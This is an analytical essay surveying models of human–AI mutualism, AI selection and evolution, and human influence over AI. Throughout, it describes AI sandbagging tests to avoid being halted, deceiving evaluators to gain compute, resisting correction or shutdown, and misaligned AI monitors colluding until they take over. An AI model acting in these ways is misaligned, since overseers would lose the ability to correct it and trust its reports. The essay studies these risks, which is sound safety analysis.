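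Labour's share of US income has fallen to a record low, which seems to fit the pessimistic models better, but AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the decline from a peak of 66.2% in 1960, and the share had already spent most of the years since 2010 between about 54% and 57%. Economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), also says that the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

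Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that there were signs it was replacing people in some sectors, especially the young and inexperienced. These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet made most American workers unnecessary, but weak evidence about what comes next, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages keep rising until machines can do four-fifths of the tasks. Both optimists and pessimists should expect a healthy labour market at an early stage.

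Workers can lose bargaining power without any change in employment or wage figures. A clerk may keep the same job and salary after the employer installs a system that could do the work immediately, but a threat to resign is then much less effective. A more informative measure would be how long firms could operate during a strike, and whether that time is getting longer.

### A bargain over resources

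The wage models assume that people keep trading in competitive markets. Mohseni instead asks what each side would have if cooperation broke down. In his model, humanity and the population of AI systems divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and AI gets the rest. The model applies even if the two sides never negotiate, as long as the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

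The human payoff is:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−s·x)

Here s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, s is 10, and people reach the same payoff with only a tenth of the resources (x = 0.1).

AI has a goal of its own, such as proving theorems or making a profit. Its capability, κ, is how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of this productivity it would keep without human help, from 0 (it can do nothing alone) to 1 (it needs nobody). To be fully productive, a dependent AI must leave people a minimum share to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure running.

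Suppose first that AI does not care about people. If it cooperates and leaves them a share x, it achieves κ·(1 − x). If it had all the resources but no human help, it would achieve κ·θ. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never leave people a share larger than 1 − θ.

People need a share of 0.1 to match their earlier payoff. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only while AI independence is below 0.9. This assumes that the minimum share for human institutions is no more than 0.1 and that people cannot impose costs on AI. At an independence of 0.7, any share between 0.1 and 0.3 would benefit both sides. At 0.95, AI would leave people a share of at most 0.05, for a payoff of about 0.39.

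Capability does not affect this condition, because κ multiplies both sides. A more capable AI has as much reason to cooperate as a less capable one that needs people equally. Competition between AI systems for human partners does not change the limit either, since no system would offer more than 1 − θ. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something, which puts independence below 1. People will be as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need.

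### Why a bargain can leave people worse off than before

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. For example, a village might live off a lake until a canning company arrives with large boats. The boats take most of the fish, so villagers who refuse the company's wages cannot go back to living off the lake. They may rationally accept wages that leave them poorer than they were before the company came.

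Mohseni distinguishes the baseline, which is how well people lived before AI, from the disagreement point, which is how well they would live if bargaining failed. An agreement only has to leave people better off than the disagreement point. That point may be far below the baseline if AI systems have by then bought up land and electricity, or if a breakdown in bargaining leads to fighting.

Suppose s is still 10, a breakdown would halve people's pre-AI payoff from 0.63 to 0.32, and human institutions need a share of 0.05. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer only that share. People would accept because they would get 0.39, which is more than a breakdown would leave them, though less than they had before AI. This holds even if AI depends on them completely, as plantation owners depended on enslaved workers.

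Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameter values. In 62% of them, a deal existed that would benefit both sides even if AI did not care about people, but people ended up better off in only 37%, because AI used its bargaining power. The percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

People have a second kind of leverage if they can make a breakdown harmful to AI, for instance by cutting off power to data centres. In the example, people facing a fully independent AI could keep their earlier payoff if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it would otherwise achieve. If AI became ten times as capable while the damage people could do stayed the same, that damage would fall from 20% of AI's output to 2%. A relationship based only on threats is also not mutualism, since AI would do better without people.

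### The four premises

The full argument has four premises:

1. Mutualism between people and AI lasts only as long as people are better off than they were before AI.
2. People are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over it or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people cease to have enough leverage.
4. AI remains sufficiently aligned only as long as misaligned variants reliably suffer sanctions.

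The first premise is a definition, and the third is an assumption. Mohseni derives the second from the bargaining model and the fourth from a separate model of competing AI variants. The first three premises together imply that mutualism with highly capable AI requires alignment, and all four imply that it requires reliable sanctions.

The assumption that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable also makes the relation one-way. The equations don't make independence rise with capability, because the modeller sets the two numbers separately. Mohseni supports the assumption by pointing out that AI may learn to do all human work and that robots may take over the supply chain for computing, but concedes that dependence could last if new tasks for people kept appearing. The model therefore shows what would follow if people lost their leverage, but doesn't establish whether they will.

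But the loss could come early. In Mohseni's main illustration, resources are only three times as productive, so people need a third of them. Exchange could in principle work until AI's independence reached about 0.67, but it fails at about 0.34 because AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence.

### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, they match their earlier payoff only if AI cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment by a number α from 0 to 1, which is the weight AI gives to the human payoff, with the remaining weight on its own goal. Leaving people a share of 0.1 costs AI 0.1·κ of its goal and brings them a payoff of 0.63. AI is willing to do this only if α·0.63 is greater than (1 − α)·0.1·κ, which means that α must be above

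0.1·κ / (0.1·κ + 0.63)

This is a lower bound that holds however the two sides bargain. If AI has all the bargaining power, a second formula in the paper gives the exact requirement, which is somewhat higher:

| Capability κ | Lower bound on alignment | Requirement if AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A more capable AI gives up more of its goal with each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them before it will leave them any. The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units the modeller uses to compare theorems with human welfare. They rise towards 1 whatever the units, but only if AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to what people need.

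These results concern how well people live, not how much influence they have. In an extension, Mohseni supposes that people also value being able to correct AI, and that no amount of wealth could make up for losing that ability completely. AI then needs to care about people enough to tolerate being corrected.

If people put half their weight on control and would use it to correct AI half the time, α must be at least 0.5 for an AI that would otherwise achieve its goal in full. If they would always use it, α must be at least 0.67. More effective oversight gives AI more reason to resist it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes strong oversight can make up for weak alignment.

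### Sanctions and their tipping point

Some AI systems may leave people less than others do. In Mohseni's second model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If an aligned variant leaves people a share of, say, 0.1 and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing, the misaligned variant grows faster unless it suffers some loss. Any such loss counts as a sanction, whether monitors penalize the variant, developers retire it or customers stop using it.

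Suppose monitors catch misaligned variants half the time and take away 30% of their resources when they do. The expected loss is 0.15, more than the 0.1 that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch them only 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.09 and misaligned variants spread. Detection could well get worse as AI improves, since more capable systems may be better at hiding what they do.

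There is a tipping point if the monitors are AI systems from the same population and the misaligned ones never report anyone, because fewer monitors report as misaligned variants become more common. Suppose the monitors would catch half of all misaligned variants if every monitor were honest, and the penalty is still 30%. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.1/0.15, or one-third. Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more.

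In the model, outside monitors can reverse the takeover. If people or separate AI systems kept catching half of the misaligned variants, however common they became, the expected loss would stay at 0.15 and misaligned variants would decline from any starting point. The takeover is permanent only if nobody outside the population still has the skill and authority to keep catching them.

### Promises that AI cannot keep

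Suppose people now receive 5 units of benefit from their dealings with AI. A more capable, independent AI could give them 8 and keep far more for itself than it has today, so both sides would gain from developing it. But once independent, it would have no reason to give them more than 2. People who understood this would stop its development while they could and stay at 5, although both sides would prefer a reliable promise of 8.

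Economists call this a commitment problem. A credible commitment would solve it. Mohseni argues that people should set one up while they can still halt the transition, because later they would have to negotiate with a stronger AI. Contracts and property rights for AI might help while AI still gains from trade with people.

Partial alignment can make people more likely to halt AI development wastefully. In Mohseni's worked example, they do so in 65% of the situations considered when AI has no alignment, in 86% when alignment (α) is 0.8, and in none when α is at least 0.998. A fairly well-aligned AI treats people well at first, so they have more to lose by continuing development.

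People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. Highly capable systems all hide their ability under certain conditions, including that they lose little by hiding it and that such systems are not too common. Mohseni therefore recommends that people not base the decision to halt on capability alone.

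### Who holds the leverage

Humanity bargains as many separate parties. Imagine that AI needs electricity and can buy it from any of ten towns. If one town asks for a fair share of the gains, another can offer to accept slightly less, and the bidding continues until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. This happens however badly AI needs the electricity. If the towns sold through a single cartel, they could hold out for more, as could a town that owned the only power station.

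Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something that AI cannot get elsewhere. This is also why migrant workers in Qatar have so little leverage. The same point also complicates proposals to keep AI under control by restricting chips and data centres, because the leverage would go to whoever controlled the chips.

In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of people control what AI depends on. This elite stays above its earlier payoff without any alignment until AI's independence from humans reaches about 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5. So most of humanity could lose out long before AI stops needing humans. The gap is this large because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose. With the elite's figures, the majority would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

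### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partnerships in biology last. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni argues that they survive because their hosts still need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. Most mitochondrial genes have also moved to the host's nucleus, so the host controls how mitochondria reproduce. A similar partnership with AI would let people survive but leave them almost no influence.

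But the example also counts against Mohseni's third premise, because it shows that a growing gap in ability does not by itself end dependence. Hosts have become far more complex than their mitochondria, and nearly all hosts still need them.

Horses are the more familiar warning. Most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though they must still have had a comparative advantage in something. Horses needed urban land and human attention, and their owners found better uses for both. Smith observes that the cost of feeding them was not the main reason, since food was getting cheaper.

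Unlike people, horses never owned land and could not pass laws against tractors. People own nearly everything that AI currently uses. The comparison with horses is a good guide to what happens to a party that nobody needs and that has no other leverage, but a poor guide to whether people will end up in that position. Many horses today live well because someone is fond of them, which is roughly what the alignment results would predict.

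### AI that wants little, and AI that leaves people alone

The need for nearly perfect alignment depends on AI having goals it can never fully satisfy. An AI whose goal is an accurate weather forecast for tomorrow soon has all the computers it can use, and it loses nothing by leaving the rest to people. In the cases where people were weakest, Mohseni found that the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value AI places on resources grows with its capability, and 0.51 if it doesn't.

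Economic growth can have a similar effect by reducing the resources needed to support people. If resources in human hands become 100 times as productive while AI's capability also reaches 100, people need only a hundredth as many resources, and the lower bound on alignment is 0.61 instead of 0.94. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy. Many of today's agents have limited tasks, but Luna's instruction to turn a profit had no upper limit.

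An AI that does not need people might also ignore them. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's argument that such an AI would have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that if people lost nothing when cooperation ended, so that their disagreement point equaled their baseline, they would be no worse off than before AI, although the mutualism would be over.

AI would leave people alone only if it wanted nothing that they use. Otherwise it could harm them without hostility, by outbidding them. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. Even if AI did leave people alone, they would have no influence over it. They might keep their farms and parliaments for a century, but they would have no way to object if AI then found a use for the farmland.

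## Selection: whether competition among AI systems favours those that ignore people

An AI system that takes all the farmland may outcompete one that leaves people a share. In Mohseni's model, reliable sanctions prevent this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that safeguards will hold up well against competition, and expects the most successful AI systems to be those that put their own spread ahead of people's interests. If that is right, people would lose influence even if engineers built many well-behaved systems, because other systems would replace the well-behaved ones.

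### Whether AI systems evolve

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by selection: individuals must differ, each generation must resemble the one before, and some of the differences must affect how many copies or descendants an individual leaves. None of them requires genes, so languages, recipes and software can meet them too.

AI systems seem to meet all three. Models differ in ability, price and manner. Developers reuse code, data and training methods, so a new model resembles its predecessors even when its weights are new. Companies run more copies of the models that sell. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Chrome spread because people preferred it. Microsoft stopped developing Internet Explorer in 2022 and replaced it with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

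Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but doubt that this reveals much. Companies can borrow ideas from competitors, whereas animals can hardly borrow genes from other species, and engineers can redesign a product from scratch instead of waiting for small accidental improvements. Most importantly, the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting.

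Several parties select among AI systems. Users pick the assistant they find most helpful, developers decide which version to release, and investors decide which companies can afford to train another. States buy some systems and ban others. AI systems have begun to select too, since an agent that chooses a model for a subtask adds to the demand for that model. These parties can favour different traits, as when users enjoy flattery that a developer is trying to train out.

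### The argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks's argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will vary, inherit features from earlier systems and spread at different rates.
2. Competition between companies and between states will weaken safety measures, so competitive success will largely decide which systems spread.
3. Selection usually favours selfish traits, which help their bearers spread at the expense of others.
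4. The things that make animals and people cooperate with one another will not make advanced AI cooperate with people.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that people will lose control to them.

"Selfish" has an unusually broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, applies it to any trait that expands AI's influence to people's detriment. An AI that puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. The broad meaning makes the third premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, because a system that replaces workers on its owner's orders still does what some person wants.

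Other examples are more worrying. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the same options, plus some profitable illegal ones. Or suppose firms can remove one accounting system in an afternoon, but would need a year to remove another because it is entangled with payroll and tax. After a decade, more copies of the entangled system will probably still be running, although nobody chose it for that reason and it had no goal of staying in use.

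Hendrycks supports the second premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform far better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they would accept a system that worked against them.

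The fourth premise depends on how cooperation evolves. Animals help others who are likely to return the favour, but a very advanced AI may gain nothing from people's favours. Animals also help their relatives, but people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that has not led people to treat cows well. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems would gain by including people only if people contributed something. The points about favours and groups assume that AI no longer needs people, and Mohseni also assumed this without deriving it.

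### How a small advantage spreads, and what stops it

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation. If x is a variant's share of the population, its share after one round of copying is:

next x = x·f / m

Here f is the variant's growth factor (the number of copies each copy leaves in the next round), and m is the population's average growth factor. A variant gains share whenever it grows faster than average.

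Suppose 1% of AI systems ignore people's interests and grow by a factor of 1.05 per round, while the rest do not grow. The average growth factor is then 1.0005, so the share of systems that ignore people rises from 1% to about 1.05% in the first round. That change is hardly noticeable, but these systems make up more than half of the population after 95 rounds and more than 99% after 189.

Now suppose people remove a share p of the variant's copies in every round. Its growth factor becomes 1.05·(1 − p), which is below 1 if p is more than about 4.8%. With a penalty of 10%, the factor is 0.945, and the variant would shrink from half of the population to less than 1% in 82 rounds. A larger advantage needs a larger penalty and leaves less time to apply it:

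| Growth advantage | Rounds to grow from 1% to more than half | Penalty that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 26 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 12 | 33.3% |

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. If a round is one of Lo and Zhao's generations, which last three months to a year, a variant with a 5% advantage would need between 24 and 95 years to pass half. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that redesign themselves many times an hour, in which case it might take less than a day.

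The penalty also has to reach enough of the copies. If copies move freely between countries and only four in ten face the 10% penalty, the average penalty is 4% and the variant spreads. If they don't move between countries, the variant dies out where people penalise it and takes over elsewhere.

The example assumes that systems that ignore people have an advantage, but the equation does not require this. If customers preferred considerate systems strongly enough, f would be below 1 without any penalty and, by the same arithmetic, selfish systems would disappear.

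### Breeding instead of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich point out that spaniels meet Lewontin's conditions, just as wolves do. People have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through the argument. The minimal definition covers both wolves and spaniels, but the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild.

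Domestication here means human control over reproduction. By this definition, AI is still domesticated, because GPT-4 didn't compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself. House cats are a doubtful case, since most of them choose their own mates. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

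Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with animal breeding and rejects it, because breeders may have little choice. A farmer whose neighbours all sell faster horses will breed for speed, even if he prefers calm ones. Similarly, a company may pick the model that keeps it in business over the one it thinks best for the world. Hendrycks therefore counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

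Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safe flights and regulators require them. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power, but they concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well.

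Aviation shows that competition does not always erode safety. Plane crashes are easy to notice and to trace to an airline, so passengers can punish the airline responsible. A gradual loss of influence is harder to notice, and the product causing it may be the one customers like most, so they are unlikely to punish the company for making them dependent.

A second objection to the comparison is that people breed AI for a different kind of trait. Farmers can select cows for milk for centuries without making them better at opening gates. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected traits that had no effect on the breeders' control over reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could erode that control.

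A very capable system might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a system that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfish AI out of nothing. But a system could acquire a troublesome aim in other ways, for instance from a badly worded instruction to maximise profit, and breeders who couldn't detect the aim would keep copying it.

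### Selection for pleasing users

If users do most of the selecting, AI might evolve to serve them. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve people even slightly better to multiply until they replace the others.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a related reason for optimism. He traces values to natural selection. Animals look after themselves, for example by travelling a long way to find water, because those that didn't died out. A language model does not have to find food or repair itself to keep existing. It produces answers for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen sees no source for a drive to survive or dominate. Language models also absorb human values from the text they learn from, which Hendrycks's comparison with cows leaves out.

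This is a reasonable account of a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but it fits an agent with a standing goal less well. Luna's instruction to turn a profit came from people, but an agent with that instruction has a reason to avoid being switched off, since a closed shop earns nothing. Heylighen rejects this kind of reasoning because no real system could calculate the best way to pursue a single overriding goal in an open-ended world. But an agent doesn't need that calculation to infer that it can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. The accounting system that takes a year to remove doesn't need a goal to persist, because selection acts on its effects on the firm.

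Selection by users does protect human influence in one important way. If people start to want shorter answers, models that give shorter answers will spread, which is the kind of response the definition of influence requires. But this protection may not be enough, for several reasons.

Users reward what seems helpful. Hendrycks notes that when people train a model by approving answers they believe are true, they also reward it for agreeing with their mistakes. Users of Claude gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered potentially disempowering.

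Helpful AI systems can also weaken the people who choose among them, even if every purchase is a free choice. Hendrycks describes a future in which AI keeps making the world more complicated while people become less able to cope without it, although each system has only done what they asked.

The person affected by an AI system is often someone other than its user. An insurer, for example, chooses the system that assesses claims and may well prefer one that rejects more of them. Claimants have no say in this choice unless they can change insurers or complain to a regulator. As AI agents buy more services from other agents, the user a system has to satisfy may itself be an AI agent.

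### AI systems that design their successors

Both sides of the argument about breeding draw on biology, where offspring closely resemble their parents. Biology may be a poor guide if AI systems write their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution with deliberate design in place of random mutation.

In the usual biological model, small random mutations move a population back and forth among a fixed set of possible genomes. Harris instead imagines an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on the program itself, and the process never returns to an earlier point on the tree. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its successors.

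A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose people fund three successors for program A, but each of those is mediocre and gets only one successor, as do all the programs after it. Program B gets one successor, but every later program in its line gets two. A's line stays at three members per generation, while B's grows from one to two to four over the first three generations and eventually takes up nearly all of the computing power. A test of A and B themselves would have favoured A, even though B's line does better in the long run. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B.

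Harris's first result is that fitness need not rise. In biology, average fitness cannot fall without mutation. But a program that designs its own successor might design a worse one, which then designs one that is worse still, and the basic model allows this to continue until fitness approaches zero.

Fitness does rise under a condition Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a frozen copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more frozen copies. A good design is then never lost, even if all its other successors are failures. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any reachable program can have.

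A weaker condition, η-locking, requires only that each program have a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. It guarantees a long-run average growth factor of at least η times the maximum. If η is 0.1 and the maximum is 10, the guaranteed growth factor is only 1, so the population might not grow at all. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very poor programs can keep appearing even under η-locking.

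High fitness is good for people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Suppose a program can gain computing power through real ability, worth up to 10 points of fitness, and by fooling its evaluators, worth up to 3. Harris shows that if the two traits evolve independently and the locking condition holds, the population approaches 13 points, with as much deception as possible. Even when fitness tracks usefulness well, a single disastrous program could do more harm than all the good ones do good.

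Harris suggests awarding computing power to programs for performance on objective tasks, without human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tasks, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human judges. However, if a fixed test decides which programs get copied, people can influence the selection only through the design of the test. They would need to notice when the test had stopped measuring what they cared about, and still be able to replace it.

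The model assumes that people keep control of the computing power, so it can't show whether they will. People's rule for sharing it out shapes which programs exist, but nothing the programs do changes the rule. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and how people might react to what they observe. The theorems are best read as advice on how to use control over copying while people have it.

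### Becoming part of the same organism

Hendrycks expects AI to outcompete people, while Boudry and Friederich hope that people will keep selecting AI systems the way breeders select animals. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider an outcome in which neither happens because humans and AI stop being separate.

This has happened before, when bacteria became the mitochondria of complex cells and when single cells stayed together to form multicellular animals. In each case, parts that had reproduced independently became a new whole, and selection began to act on the whole. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a similar process in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and in the feedback loop in which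 people train AI and AI then changes how people behave. They imagine a future in which people supply energy and reproduction while AI serves as the centre for information.

Selection could act on the combination of people and AI only if the two reproduced together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by Rainey, supposes that AI algorithms pass from parents' devices to their children's. An assistant that helped a family raise healthy children would then leave more copies of itself. Today, however, one model serves millions of unrelated people, and its success depends on sales, not on whether its users have children.

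Shared reproduction would give AI a strong reason to keep people alive and fertile, which addresses Hendrycks's fear of displacement. It would do less to preserve people's influence, as the case of mitochondria suggests. Hochberg points out that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy yet produced more complex and stable forms of life, and he doesn't see such a change as necessarily threatening. People who value their autonomy might disagree, though after such a transition they might not be separate enough to hold their own opinions.

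### Who decides what gets copied

Hendrycks partly agrees with Boudry and Friederich. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources. Hendrycks accepts that people might always control which AI systems are fittest, but considers this unlikely by default. Landry adds that selection outside human control would favour physical conditions hostile to life.

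Biologists now disagree about how close that situation is. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Boudry, Quillette, 2026) accepts the distinction but argues that the danger is further away than *Evolvable AI* suggests. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle that uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for delaying affordable precautions. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable way for regulators to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

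People could also lose control over copying without any AI going feral. Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent systems to plan their own evolution, so natural selection would matter less and less. That makes blindly evolved selfishness less likely, but it would still leave people out of the decision. People could also lose control in a more ordinary way, inside the companies themselves. Agents could propose the next model, run the tests and recommend the winner. A manager with formal control over which system was copied could then approve it because every competitor was about to release something similar.

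One could test whether such control is real by looking for cases in which people reject the best-performing model because of how it behaves, then checking whether that model remains unused or a competitor releases a similar one the following month.

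## Mutual influence: a model in which human help shapes AI behaviour

People shape AI when they refuse to copy a capable model because of how it behaves. They might also shape it by choosing which failed systems to repair. In Lo and Zhao's model, these choices can make helpful AI spread, even without bans or penalties, as long as people favour the systems that help them and those systems still need repairs.

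### Failures that hit a whole lineage

Each AI lineage in the model inherits a tendency to help people. Its helpful share, f, is the probability that any one of its instances helps in a given generation. An instance that helps gives up a fraction c of its growth to provide a service, for example by spending revenue on public health instead of more servers. The other instances use all their resources to copy themselves.

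In a normal generation, helping people only reduces the number of copies an instance leaves. Helping can benefit the instance when there is a shock, such as a fault in shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Shocks occur in a proportion p of generations and hit all instances at once. After a shock, an instance leaves copies only if people restore it or its lineage can repair itself. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At s = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at s = 0.5 they choose at random.

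Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations, helping lowers an instance's growth factor by 10%, targeting is perfect and no lineage can repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage that always helps survives, but its growth is reduced by the full 10% in every normal generation. In a third lineage, one instance in five helps, so the growth factor is only 2% lower in normal generations, but in a shock the lineage gets back only a fifth as many copies as it would if every instance had helped. After 100 generations with two shocks, the third lineage is about 170 times as large as the second.

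The helpful instances work like insurance for their lineage. Lineages with about the right amount of this insurance become more common, whether or not any AI system understands or wants it.

### Benefits that every lineage shares

If people restore AI systems at random after a shock, selection removes the lineages that help people. A healthier and larger population can repair more machines, but it repairs helpful and unhelpful lineages alike. Helpful lineages therefore leave just as many copies as unhelpful ones after a shock, and 10% fewer in every normal generation, because only they bear the burden of keeping people healthy. Butler's hope rested on something like the opposite expectation, that AI that depends on people would do well by keeping them healthy and numerous.

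The same thing can happen to a shopkeeper who pays to clean the whole street. The clean street brings customers to the neighbours too, and the neighbours have lower costs because they didn't pay for the cleaning.

With random restoration, people would have no influence over how AI behaves, even if it could not survive a single shock without them. They gain influence only when their help depends on what the AI does. The bargaining models led to a similar conclusion, that being needed is worth little to people who cannot or do not withhold anything.

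### How much helpfulness selection favours

With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage multiplies by f·h in a shock, where h is the number of copies that people restore for each instance they help. In a normal generation it multiplies by m·(1 − c·f), where m is the growth factor of an instance that doesn't help. Its long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

p·log(f·h) + (1 − p)·log(m·(1 − c·f))

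This is largest when f = p/c (or at f = 1, if p/c is more than 1). With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, selection therefore favours a helpful share of 0.20.

For imperfect targeting and lineages that can partly repair themselves, Lo and Zhao derive:

f = p/c − (1 − p)·(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)·R/r

Here r is 2s − 1, which is 0 for random targeting and 1 for perfect targeting. R is a lineage's capacity to repair itself, divided by people's capacity to repair it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. The formula applies when people only restore systems after shocks and never reward them at other times.

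The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when helping is a greater burden. The term with 1 − s subtracts the human help that reaches unhelpful instances by mistake, since a lineage can get that help without helping humans. The term with R subtracts the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable. Dividing by r makes both deductions larger when targeting is poor.

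With p and c as before, the formula gives:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair (R = 0) | R = 0.10 | R = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with perfect targeting, helpfulness disappears once R reaches about 0.204, when AI's own repair capacity is only a fifth of people's. At 95% accuracy, the limit on R is about 0.13. If AI cannot repair itself at all, people still need accuracy above 85.5%, which is a demanding standard when the systems they are judging may be cleverer than they are.

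Under the formula, halving the frequency of shocks also halves p/c, so engineers who make AI more reliable give it less reason to help. People could perhaps offset this with deliberate interruptions, such as licences that lapse regularly and that only helpful systems can renew.

Rewards in normal times work much better than rescue alone. If people also give the instances they favour extra resources worth 5% of normal growth, with 95% accuracy, the helpful share roughly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.31. A reward of a little over 11% makes up for everything an instance loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages that always help, however rare shocks are. Customers who pay more for considerate systems may therefore matter more than anything people do in an emergency.

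### If every copy does the same thing

The insurance works because some instances of a lineage help while others don't. Lo and Zhao assume that instances act independently, which seems doubtful for copies of one model that share weights and often instructions. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage help or none do in each generation. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping.

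The conditions for complete helpfulness are strict. With the same shock rate and cost, and no self-repair, people would need to be about 99.4% accurate. With perfect targeting, helpfulness would disappear once AI's self-repair exceeded about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of 20%. Real lineages probably lie between the two extremes, so the figures in the table may well be too optimistic.

### Whether people help the right systems

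In one small case, people have already brought back an AI system they liked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o that spring because it flattered people too much.

People may reward AI behaviour they like even when it doesn't help them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. If preferences like these decided which systems to restore, targeting could be worse than random.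 The model in this section excludes that case because s is never below 0.5.

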